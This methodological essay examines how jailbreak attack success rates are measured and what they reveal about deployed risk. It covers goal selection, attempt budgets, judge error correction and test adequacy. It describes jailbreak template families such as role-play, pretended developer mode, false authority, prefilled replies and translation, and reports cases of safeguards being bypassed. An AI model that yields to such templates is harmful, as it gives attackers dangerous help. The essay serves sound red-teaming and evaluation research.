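# What attack success rates from red-team templates say about deployed risk

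## Red-team templates and the two questions asked of them

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security, and with language models it mostly consists of writing prompts. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and often add filters. A red team looks for wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the refusals and filters.

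Red-teaming traditionally produced a collection of bad outputs, with notes on how the testers obtained them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from that qualitative use towards numbers, above all the attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests that count as successful attacks. Governments publish such numbers too. In September 2025 the US standards agency NIST reported that the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under one common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. To judge whether such a figure measures danger in the world, a reader has to know how testers arrive at it.

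### How a template suite works

A template-driven red team starts with a list of goals, each a harmful request that the team tries to get the model to fulfil. It then collects attack templates, which are reusable wrappers with a slot for any goal. The team fixes the model's configuration (the version, the operator's standing instructions, and the randomness of the replies), sends the wrapped goals, and passes the responses to a judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Suppose a team combines 50 goals with 10 templates to make 500 prompts. If the judge counts 90 of the 500 responses as successes, the attack success rate (ASR) is 18%. Other teams report the percentage of goals for which at least one of several attempts succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state which of the two measures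 they are using.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a suite was built. MLCommons is an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The team began by running about 12,000 public test prompts on 12 models. Within each of 11 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, it kept the prompts that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two models, as evidence that the request could elicit something harmful. It ranked these by how many models had responded safely, so that an attack would have safe responses to change. From the top 75 in each category, two human reviewers picked 24, preferring short, direct requests that would fit into many different wrappers, for a total of 264 goals.

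The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Most jailbreaking techniques have adjustable settings, so the team tested a range of settings on about 15 spare prompts and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. It then sent the goals, both plain and wrapped in attacks, to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with matched generation settings and no conversation history. A judge made up of several language models scored each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and separately on whether it gave usable help. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale counted as a violation. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain goals to 18.65% on wrapped ones.

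Maple and colleagues keep the templates secret but report results by type. Role-play templates, which put the request inside a story or a character, succeeded most often, at 35.7% on average, followed by templates that require the answer in a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings that disguise the text, direct instructions to disregard the rules, and small changes to the wording each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. According to MLCommons, an earlier version of the benchmark also included misdirection and cross-language attacks. Other red teams use templates in which the user claims special authority, or which supply the opening of the model's reply.

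Templates are appealing because one new template, applied to a list of 50 goals, yields 50 new tests. A team can also run the same prompts on next month's version and see whether the results change. Sending each goal both plain and wrapped holds the harmful request constant, so a difference in the results is at least partly due to the wrapper. Templates also resemble part of the real threat, since an unskilled person can reuse a wrapper to put many harmful requests to a model without inventing a new trick each time.

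But at almost every step of the MLCommons procedure, the team selected prompts that would be informative to test. It chose goals that most but not all models refuse, and it chose attack settings because they worked best. These choices are sensible for finding weaknesses. The team never sampled what users type, and Maple and colleagues caution that their goals are not a random sample of each hazard.

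### Failure, demand and severity

Reliability engineers have terms for the missing part. A demand is one unit of use, such as a request or a whole conversation, depending on what one chooses to count. A failure is a demand on which the system produces a specified harmful output. Someone has to specify that output beforehand, and reasonable people do so differently. Severity is how bad the resulting harm is.

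Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day and a red team has found two prompts on which it always fails. One is a clumsily worded question about medicine doses, which 2,000 ordinary users type each day. The other is a long role-play prompt that three people a year will send. Each counts as one successful attack in the test results. In deployment, the dosage question causes a failure in one of every 5,000 conversations, while the role-play prompt causes one in fewer than one in a billion. Whether the role-play prompt is negligible depends on how harmful its output is. If the dosage answer is slightly wrong and users see the correct dose on the packet, but the role-play prompt produces competent help with a pathogen, most people would want the role-play prompt fixed first.

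The severity of a red-team finding depends on both the prompt and the response. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) explains how the data company Scale grades findings. Graders score what the user asked for before they read the reply, then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

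Under a draft severity scale from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a jailbreak's severity also depends on what tools attackers already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, when (the example assumes) no other tool could find it, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak with the same result rates zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic uses "severity" more broadly than the definition above, since its scale adds up four scores: how far the technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The last two scores bear on how soon misuse might start, but none of the four measures how often it happens.

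Maple and colleagues define risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with the severity of its consequences. For a system in use, the likelihood is the deployment failure rate, the share of real demands on which the system produces a specified harmful output. Deployed risk combines this rate with severity. An ASR of 18.65% is also a kind of likelihood, but it is measured over prompts that the testers assembled.

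### Can it fail, and how often does it?

Two questions about any system of this kind are easy to confuse. The first is whether someone can make it fail, and how much effort that takes. The second is how often it fails in use.

Worst-case discovery is testing that searches for failures and for the least effort needed to cause them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, is a nearly pure example. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for plans to attack people or the electrical grid. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing, removing text or suspending accounts, but the investigators got round them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each platform in under 12 hours. GAO used research, surveillance and expert interviews to check that the information was viable. It needed no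 success rate, because one viable plan is enough to show that a platform can produce one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASRs.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for the model Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000, but warned that this does not certify the models as safe. This measure uses a success rate as a threshold, which is arguably more useful than reporting the rate alone.

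The denominator of the deployment failure rate is everything users send, including ordinary requests, such as recipes and homework help, that a template suite leaves out. Oathout and colleagues report that on 1,849 human-written misuse prompts, one open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. They also note that the people who ask AI models for security help are overwhelmingly developers, students and defenders. The share of real security conversations that go wrong could therefore be far below 44%, but the test doesn't measure it.

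A system can do badly on one question and well on the other. A model that is easy to break may seldom fail in use if few of its users try to break it. The reverse can also happen. Three of the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses less often to wrapped goals than to plain ones, so a model with a low ASR can still do worse on undisguised requests.

Software engineers made this distinction long before language models. They use test adequacy measures and mutation testing (planting faults to see whether the tests detect them) to assess how good a set of tests is at finding failures, and reliability estimation to work out how often failures happen under an operational profile, meaning the mix of demands and conditions in real use.

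### Which decisions need which answer

A developer deciding whether to patch a jailbreak mostly needs the results of discovery, which show that the technique works, how easily it works, and what it yields. Frequency helps in deciding which jailbreaks to patch first. Disagreements between outside researchers and developers are often about severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports from experience as head of FAR.AI that labs listen to findings but contest how severe they are, and set their own timetables for updating safeguards. A higher success rate will not settle that kind of dispute, because severity depends on what the outputs are worth to an attacker.

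Release decisions need answers to both questions, and how much each answer matters depends on the harm. If one success could help someone kill many people, the existence of a reusable template that takes little effort to use is a strong reason to hold a model back, even if few users would ever send it. Testers can nearly always find some prompt that produces defamatory or insulting text, so they learn little from finding one, and the decision depends mostly on the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use.

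Frequency matters most to insurers. An insurer that covers a company's chatbot needs to estimate expected claims, which depend on how often the chatbot fails on that company's own traffic and how much each failure costs. The insurer should also consider the worst case, because a template that works on every customer's copy of the same model could cause many claims at once.

How useful a product comparison is depends on the buyer. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index, built partly on adversarial tests, to help buyers choose models for particular uses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models by how likely each attack attempt is to succeed. A government agency worried about deliberate misuse can use rankings like these fairly directly, provided the attacks tested resemble the ones it fears. A travel company choosing an assistant for its booking page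 learns much less, because its customers' questions look nothing like the test prompts.

### Two published rates and what readers make of them

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI with harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every request made without a template. With three templates (a pretended developer mode, a claim of special authority, and a reply with its opening written in advance), the attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain. They took an attacker between 15 and 150 minutes of effort, and the quickest used a jailbreak posted on social media for the model's predecessor. Struppek and colleagues conclude that low-skill actors can extract harmful content at scale, and that a shared bypass "enables widespread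 misuse indefinitely" because nobody can patch copies of the model already in circulation.

The word "can" in that conclusion is well supported, but the article offers no data on how much misuse takes place. A reader who concludes that nearly every dangerous conversation with DeepSeek-V4-Pro ends in harmful help has added an assumption about who asks and how many of them use a template.

The same model appears in the MLCommons benchmark, where it did slightly better on wrapped goals than on plain ones. The two results conflict if they are read as general rates of failure under attack, but the tests used different goals, templates and judges. Maple and colleagues leave open whether the models with such results recognised the attacks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or benefited from mistakes by the judge. The results are consistent if they are read as evidence of whether a bypass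 exists, because the failure of other templates doesn't remove the fifteen-minute bypass.

Low rates can lead readers to underestimate deployed risk. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Its headline suggested that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page hijack the agent reading it. The "may" is fair, and the article adds that the zero holds only with an extra safeguard switched on. In a more general prompt-injection test, it reports, attackers still got through 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A company can't rely on the zero result if it runs the agent without that safeguard or on pages unlike those in the 129 scenarios.

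## What the percentage estimates: goals, attempts and judges

FAR.AI's 98% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the zero successes against Opus 5's browser agent both accurately describe what happened in a test, but it is a mistake to treat either figure as a property of the model. Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Even if nobody disputes those numbers, saying that the new drug is better is a further claim about patients outside the trial. That claim depends on whether the trial estimated the right quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. A doctor would reject a comparison of two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part. Published comparisons of ASRs often set different quantities against each other in the same way.

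### The choices behind an attack success rate

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that a red team write down three things before testing. The success criterion specifies which responses an ideal adjudicator would count as harmful. The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the team's list is supposed to represent. The conditions specify what the attacker can see, change and spend. The team also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. Together, these choices define the ASR's estimand, which is the probability that a goal drawn from that distribution meets the criterion under those conditions.

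A real test has to use a list of goals in place of the distribution and a judge in place of the ideal adjudicator. Two rates can therefore be incomparable because they estimate different quantities, or because one of these substitutes is poor. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a precise but useless criterion, which counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around that rate, but the rate still wouldn't measure safety.

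Many suites, including MLCommons', have no defined distribution of goals, so their rates apply to the listed goals and, more loosely, to similar ones.

### One run, three rates

Even a team that has fixed its goals and its judge can report very different numbers from the same results. Suppose a team tries each of 10 templates once on each of 100 goals, for 1,000 prompts in total, and the judge marks 120 responses as successes. Template A succeeds on 80 goals. The other nine templates together succeed on 40 of their 900 prompts, mostly on goals that template A also achieved, and add only five new goals.

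| What the team counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Successful prompts | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Goals broken by the best template | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Goals broken by at least one template | 85 of 100 | 85% |

Researchers use the name "attack success rate" for all three calculations. The 12% is the success rate for an attacker who picks a template at random and tries it once, which would be an odd strategy. The 80% is the rate for an attacker who already knows which template works best, and the 85% is the rate for one who tries all ten on every goal and can recognise a success.

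Template A alone would have given a per-prompt rate of 80%. Adding nine weak templates cut the rate to 12%, even though the larger suite broke more goals. Without misstating any result, a developer who wanted a low number could pad the suite with templates that fail, and a researcher who wanted a high one could report the 85%.

Picking the best template and reporting its score on the same goals also tends to overstate its success rate. Suppose all ten templates were equally good, each with a true success rate of 12%. On 100 goals, the highest-scoring template would still reach about 17% on average. Template A's lead is far too large to be luck, but a lead of a few points could be. Testing the winner again on fresh goals corrects for this.

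The same label can refer to different rates in different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" means at least one success per goal in one well-known study and the score of the best single template in another. In the invented suite, the first rate would be 85% and the second 80%. They also found that many papers leave the definition ambiguous and that their released code often omits the calculation.

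### How repeated attempts raise the rate

The invented team sent each prompt once. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that fails now may work on the next try. Let p be a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that this one fixed prompt produces the harmful behaviour on a single sampled response. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

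1 − (1 − p)^k

A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 392.

The figure of 392 comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Their own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89%. For each goal, they drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392, and had the judge assess only that one. The other attack, an automated search for text to append to the request, scored 31% with one reply per goal. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, this compares the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt. That mismatch doesn't show that the appended-text attack is stronger, but a fairer test would also give it 392 tries, using the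 candidates its search produced along the way.

Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some sampling settings make models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by drawing 49 replies to each of the same 100 goals under every setting. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the success rate on a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). But the share of goals with at least one success in 49 replies climbed as the temperature rose.

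The success rate over many attempts can rise while the single-attempt rate stays flat, because it depends on how success is spread across goals. Suppose 100 goals have an average success rate of 20% on one attempt. If every goal has a 20% chance, ten attempts will succeed on about 89 of them. If instead 20 goals always succeed and 80 never do, ten attempts will still succeed on only 20. Low temperatures resemble the second case because the model gives nearly the same reply to a request each time. At higher temperatures, many goals that had no chance of success gain a small one, while some others succeed less reliably. The average barely changes, but over 49 attempts many of the goals with small chances succeed at least once. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature.

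Some of a jailbreak's measured success may come from the number of attempts it is allowed. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per goal, but gave their baseline, the request with no jailbreak, only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 published requests, unaltered, 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at a temperature of 2.0. The share of requests with at least one success was 0.83. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 on that model, and most scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 can't be ranked against each other. The result is still a serious challenge to the claim that the jailbreaks caused most of the successes, and a study that allows many attempts per goal should give the plain request just as many.

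The formula itself needs care, since it assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Both assumptions fail in ordinary situations:

- A model with its randomness switched off returns the same reply every time, so repeating the prompt gains nothing.
- An attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal is changing p as they go, usually in the hope of raising it.
- A provider that suspends accounts after several suspicious requests cuts the sequence short.

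Putting an average success rate into the formula also gives wrong answers. The formula predicts too many broken goals when goals differ in difficulty, as in the example where attacks always succeed on 20 goals and never on the other 80, and it can predict too few when templates differ in strength. The invented suite averaged 12% success per prompt, so the formula predicts 72 broken goals after ten attempts on each. The suite broke 85 because one of the attempts on each goal used template A.

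The number of attempts can determine which attack looks best. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 goals. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of goals, compared with 32% for one that puts the request inside a layered fictional story. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fiction attack got a single response. When the team cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds and allowed the fiction attack five responses, the fiction attack scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points in this change, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the runs to see how much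 the rates vary by chance.

### Goals that break no rule

So far we have treated every goal as a genuinely harmful request. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of content that large AI providers prohibit. The unaltered requests succeeded surprisingly often, from 31% of the time on Llama 2-7B to 52% on Vicuna-7B, and 80% to 94% of the time in categories such as adult content. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those areas or something was wrong with the requests.

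Chouldechova and colleagues found that the adult-content requests included questions about how to use dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work, which a model could answer without violating any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time of the study. They judged that complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests are questions about whether the model *can* do a forbidden thing, such as produce campaign materials for particular groups, and don't include the details it would need. In the sample outputs that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

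Chu and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political activities, at over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition. With this list, a high rate may only mean that the models answered acceptable questions. The 0.83 from repeating plain requests was measured on the same list of 160, so some unknown part of it also comes from requests that a well-behaved model should answer on the first try.

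MLCommons' rule that a goal must first draw unsafe responses from two models offers some protection here. But that rule also relied on a judge, and one that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones could let a harmless goal through.

Comparing rates between types of harm can also mislead. If a model fails on 40% of the fraud goals and 10% of the weapons goals, the fraud goals may be easier to achieve. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They accept the comparison when both sets of goals reflect the harmful requests that people send to a deployed system. The difference then shows which kind of misuse succeeds more often in practice, but few published suites are built from such data.

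### What changes when the judge changes

The largest gap that Nguyen and colleagues found came from changing the judge. One of their eight attacks translates the request into languages with little training data, then translates the reply back into English. They used four languages per goal and counted the best result. With 50 goals and three models there were 150 cases, and each of three judges scored them:

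- A keyword rule, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes (96.0%).
- A classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers found 94 (62.7%).
- The language model Qwen3-30B, following published instructions to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing the reply is, found 4 (2.7%).

The translation attack ranked first of the eight under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3-30B.

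Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but here there is some direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues read the replies selected for Vicuna and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The language-model judge is not always the strictest of the three, since Qwen3-30B found 56 successes in 150 for the layered-fiction attack and the classifier found none.

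The study's limits affect both the 2.7% and the 96.0%. Nobody checked Qwen3-30B's verdicts against independent human labels, and the same model helped construct two of the attacks. The three targets are small, and two date from 2023, so we can infer little about current frontier models from the absolute rates. Still, the study shows that readers need to know the judge's criteria to tell whether an attack with a "96%" success rate produces harmful help or garbled translations.

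Judges disagree partly because they apply different definitions of success. Maple and colleagues, who could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks in their benchmark, note that researchers may count a response as successful because it doesn't refuse, because it makes a substantive attempt to answer, or because it fulfils the harmful purpose. Two judges that use different criteria will disagree even if each applies its own perfectly.

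Differences in definition don't explain all the variation in ASR, though. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) kept the judge's instructions fixed and changed only the language model following them. The ASR of one attack was 6% with one judge model, 10% with another and 88% with a third. All three judges were small (8 to 12 billion parameters), and the judge model also guided the attacks while they ran, so some of the gap may come from the attacks taking different paths. The paper proposes having a model read only the response and reconstruct the request it answers. This narrowed the range to between 36% and 48%, but it misses many real successes, particularly when a reply is too incomplete to reveal what the user asked.

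### The arithmetic of judge error

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it also marks as successes. If a is the true success rate, the expected ASR adds the real successes that the judge catches to the harmless responses that it wrongly flags:

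E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The two error rates can differ between models even when the judge's overall accuracy doesn't. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For one model, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For the other, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, which gives 60%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally safe. Something like this can happen with real systems. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often misclassified one of its characteristic safe replies as harmful, which seldom happened with other models.

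If the error rates are known, solving the equation for a removes the bias:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a compact derivation.) *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. People label a sample of responses, and the team compares these labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate TPR and FPR. The confidence interval allows for uncertainty in both the test and the labelled sample.

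Suppose the judge in the invented suite has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The overall ASR of 12% becomes (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 8.2%. The correction raises template A's rate from 80% to about 88%, because most responses to template A are real successes and the judge misses a tenth of them. For the other nine templates, we would expect a 5% FPR to produce 45 false flags in 900 harmless responses, and the judge flagged only 40. All 40 could be mistakes, including those behind the five newly broken goals that raised the share of goals broken from 80% to 85%.

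As this example suggests, an imperfect judge tends to overstate low success rates and understate high ones. With these error rates, the switch from overstating to understating happens at a true rate of one third. Well-defended models usually have low success rates, so if the judge produces any false positives, their published ASRs are more likely to be too high than too low.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the estimates of TPR and FPR. If the FPR in the invented suite were 2% instead of 5%, the corrected overall rate would be 11.4%, and if it were 10%, the rate would be 2.5%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a team needs about 200 labelled responses to get a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is little use around a rate of 8%.

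### How good are the judges?

Recent evidence conflicts on how large judges' errors are in practice. The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared language-model judges with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Averaging several judges didn't help much, and on some goals nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong label.

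But the researchers had people label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the judges would probably do much better on everything a model produces in a test. The audit is more informative about flagged responses, which are the ones that count towards an ASR. By its counts, people rated just 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, so nearly four in five of the original judge's flags were false alarms. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its breakdown of the ratings fits the counts.)

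Judging appears more reliable in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct. Its two language-model judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts. Their agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, on prompts that disguised their purpose. Three people also labelled 1,000 of the responses using the same rules, and each pair agreed 90.5% to 93.2% of the time, which suggests that the rules were clear. Reliable judging therefore seems possible when the topic is narrow and the criterion is explicit, although two judges can agree and both be wrong, as the *Coin Flip* audit found.

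Most template suites are closer to the difficult end, since they cover many harms and deliberately use disguises. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, the judge Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did so less often but agreed poorly with people on the replies of two of the five models. When the researchers tried two newer judges on those two models, the attack success rates differed by about 30%.

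Maple and colleagues chose and tuned their judge using 859 responses with human labels. Nine reviewers first labelled 40 of these independently, and their reliability score was 0.88 for the final verdict of safe or unsafe. The scores were much lower for the two scales behind the verdict: 0.54 for whether the response treated the behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave usable help. Each remaining response had a label from only one person. The team reports that language-model judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so the benchmark's headline rates on plain and wrapped goals may both be too high.

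The difference between those two rates is more reliable. If the judge makes the same errors on plain and wrapped goals, the false flags largely cancel, and the measured gap has the right sign but is somewhat too small. That assumption may not hold, because templates change the style of a reply, sometimes by design, and judges seem to struggle most with unusual replies.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when a team corrects for judge error but wrongly assumes that the error rates are the same for every model. The divisor in the correction, TPR − FPR, measures how well the judge distinguishes successes from failures, and a small divisor magnifies any mistake. If it is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the FPR can shift the corrected rate by almost ten points. Fiedler tested this on exam questions, where the right answers are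 known. In biology, one judge's divisor was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from another. Correcting both models with a single set of error rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval did not reveal the problem. The study did not include jailbreak tests, but they have the same structure and the same remedy, which is to label some responses from each model, and preferably from each type of template.

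### When attempts multiply the judge's mistakes

Repeated attempts increase the effect of judge errors. If a goal counts as broken when the judge flags any one of k responses, each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. With 50 attempts per goal, about 39.5% of goals would count as broken even if the model never gave a harmful answer. This calculation assumes that the false flags are independent, and errors concentrated on certain goals would inflate the rate less.

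Their own experiment with repetition suggests the effect is substantial. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, the trained classifier for 80% of them, and Qwen3-30B for 50%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One team member estimated the real figure at about 42% from an informal reading.

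This bears on the 0.83 that Chouldechova and colleagues obtained by repeating plain requests, because they used the same trained classifier and sampled at a higher temperature, which would tend to produce more incoherent text. The true figure could be well below 0.83, which makes 0.83 a poor estimate of how often repetition alone gets harmful help. The original comparison still wouldn't hold, since each jailbreak also had some 50 chances to be wrongly scored as a success. Still, 42% is far from zero, so a model that refuses a plain request once may answer it eventually.

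In the *Coin Flip* audit, the attack that relied most on repetition made up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack before the researchers accounted for false flags and the lowest afterwards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal, rather than stopping at the first, so that one mistake by the judge doesn't determine the result.

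When real failures are rare, even an excellent judge's false flags can far outnumber them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives one harmful response in a million and a judge checks all million. The judge catches every real failure and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless responses. It will flag the one real failure and about 1,000 harmless responses, so the measured rate will be about 0.1%, a thousand times the true rate.

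The correction still works in principle, but it subtracts two nearly identical numbers. If people label 10,000 harmless responses to estimate the FPR, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.03 percentage points, some 300 times the rate the team is trying to find. Reducing the standard error to one in a million would take about a billion labels. The measured rate will often fall below the estimated FPR, which makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. This is reasonable, but a reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence that no failures occurred.

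In this example, it would be better for people to read all 1,001 flagged responses. This is perhaps a week's work and would find the real failure. It wouldn't find failures the judge missed, so the team would still need to estimate the TPR, which is hard when there are hardly any real failures to test the judge on.

### What survives

An ASR depends on the list of goals, the attempt budget, the judge and the settings. A defensible report would include the result that template A succeeded on 80 of the invented suite's 100 goals with one response per goal, along with the judge and its error rates, the model version and the temperature. This is clumsier than "80% ASR", but another team could check it.

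Such a rate can be useful for comparisons. If next month's version of the model scores 30% with the same goals, template, budget and settings, and the judge's error rates are similar on both versions, the model has become better at resisting template A on those goals. The team should keep the result of every attempt, because the final percentage alone isn't enough to calculate the rate for a different budget or to rescore the responses with a better judge.

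Successes that a person has read and confirmed are less fragile than the percentage, because they remain successes whichever denominator the team prefers.

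## Test adequacy: how much of the attack space a template suite covers

A confirmed success shows that a model can fail, but a run of failed attacks is harder to interpret, because the model may be well defended or the attacks may all have been variations on a few ideas. Software testers have the same problem when a program passes all its tests. Since the 1970s they have used test adequacy criteria, which are rules for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough in some stated respect.

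### What passing a criterion means

One of the simplest adequacy criteria is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. Decision coverage is the share of the program's branches that are taken. US aviation rules require a stricter version for the most critical aircraft software, which also exercises the separate conditions inside each decision. Mutation score, covered in the next section, is also an adequacy measure.

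Other criteria start from the inputs. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into classes, each containing inputs that the program should treat alike, then tries at least one input from each class. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) describes an early form by Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), who built the classes by combining conditions from the specification with conditions from the code. One test per class is enough if the inputs in each class either all succeed or all fail. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) called such a class "revealing".

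Real classes seldom have this property. Hamlet and Taylor show that a partition guaranteed to have it would amount to a proof that the program is correct, which would make testing unnecessary. A team that reports full coverage and no failures can therefore say only that its tests reached every item on the list and found no failures on the inputs it chose. Low coverage supports a firmer conclusion, since tests can't find a fault in code they never run.

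### Why a clean partition test inspires little confidence

Hamlet and Taylor compared partition testing with random testing, which draws the same number of inputs but ignores the classes. In one set of simulations, a program's inputs fell into 25 classes, and each class had a small chance of being one where almost every input fails. However they varied the settings, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In a case from an earlier study, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. Partition testing was clearly better only when the tester already knew roughly where failures were likely and drew the classes around those places.

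Testing every class does even less to justify confidence that a program is reliable. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that if a program passes one test in each of 100 classes, the tester can be highly confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 25 inputs. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests on inputs drawn from real use, and choosing the classes more cleverly does not make up for the missing tests.

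Hamlet and Taylor thought partition testing was the only way to look for catastrophic failures that are too rare to find by chance. They also proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that an inexperienced programmer wrote, or that makes someone on the team uneasy. A jailbreak suite is a kind of suspicion testing, so their argument supports using one to look for failures.

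Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to think that passing a set of tests has any further significance once programmers have fixed the faults those tests exposed. The same argument applies to a common use of template suites, in which a developer patches a model against ten published templates and then reports a 0% ASR on the same ten.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

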